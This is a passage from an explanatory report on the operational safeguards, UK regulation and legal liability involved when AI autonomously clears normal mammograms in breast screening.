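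Images must be checked for readability before the AI scores them. The London researchers excluded mammograms that the first human reader had marked for retaking. Under autonomous clearance there is no first reader, so a radiographer or separate software would have to identify unreadable images.

The service also needs a staffing plan for AI outages. In the example, readers would receive 2,000 women's mammograms a week instead of 800. A short outage need not delay results much, because screening services do not read mammograms immediately. In London, the AI typically finished about 18 minutes after the screen, while the first human reading came about two days later. During a longer outage, the service would have to borrow readers or tell women to expect a delay.

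When the AI or scanner software changes, the service should stop letting the AI clear cases until it has tested the new combination and reset the threshold. The Royal College of Radiologists says radiologists worry about "unannounced or poorly explained" updates, and it wants the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) to review significant changes to AI tools. It also recommends that hospitals decide in advance which warning signs should lead to extra sampling or a temporary suspension.

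If the service later discovers a fault, it must be able to find the affected patients. A fault that lasted four weeks would leave about 4,600 cleared mammograms to reread, or 77 hours of work for one reader. Since October 2024, UK regulations have required hospitals to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the current version but only the year of installation, which is too imprecise for tracing patients. The service should therefore store the score, the threshold and the software version for every cleared case.

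### Who is responsible for a cleared case

UK law requires hospitals to ensure that staff record a clinical evaluation of each X-ray exposure, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Recording of x-ray interpretation in patients' notes*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, official guidance for England, adds that only qualified and trained people can be responsible for this evaluation, and that AI may support their decision but cannot replace it. The rule also covers mammograms and CT scans.

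The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025) defines clinical evaluation as assessing images in the context of the patient's history and examination. An AI that receives only the image could not meet that definition, however accurate it was. In January 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists described autonomous AI as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced". The statement covers radiology and cancer treatment but not dermatology, where DERM already operates autonomously.

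If an AI wrongly clears a patient, the NHS trust is the most likely target of a claim. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) summarises a statement by legal experts on how existing law applies to AI. A trust has a "non-delegable" duty of care, so it remains responsible even when it uses another company's product. It is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI was defective, but it may be able to recover money from the developer.

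The patient could still lose the claim. Courts usually ask whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support the clinician's decision. No clinician decides a cleared case, so the two sides would probably argue about the trust's choice of AI, its threshold and its monitoring. The patient must also prove that proper care would probably have prevented the harm, which would be difficult if most readers would have missed the same cancer.

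A claim against the developer may fail because the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers defective products, may not cover software sold on its own. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, is reviewing the Act's definition of a product. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm either. This matters for missed cancers, which may take years to appear. NHS Resolution advises trusts to keep records of software versions, drift monitoring and threshold changes, and to require manufacturers to hold enough indemnity cover.

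Professional bodies disagree more about liability than about monitoring. In February 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists and two other UK bodies called for compulsory checks for drift and bias, with clinicians keeping oversight, according to Healthcare Management's *Expert clinicians must be at forefront of AI revolution, say leading bodies*. The college wants a national debate on liability, and lists making the manufacturer solely responsible as one option when AI acts autonomously. Some of its members believe a clinician should always share responsibility. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for defective AI, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*.

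The public also tends to blame clinicians. In research cited in Bevan Brittan's *AI in healthcare*, 34% of people would hold the individual clinician responsible for a problem that AI missed, 24% the trust or hospital, and 6% the technology company. Another 20% said the responsibility should be shared.

A national commission set up by the MHRA published its recommendations in September 2026. They include staged authorisation of new AI models, continuous monitoring in use and stronger powers for the regulator (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission also wants contracts to set out the duties of manufacturers and healthcare providers, and wants patients to have access to redress when care falls short (HTN, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The government has not yet formally responded.
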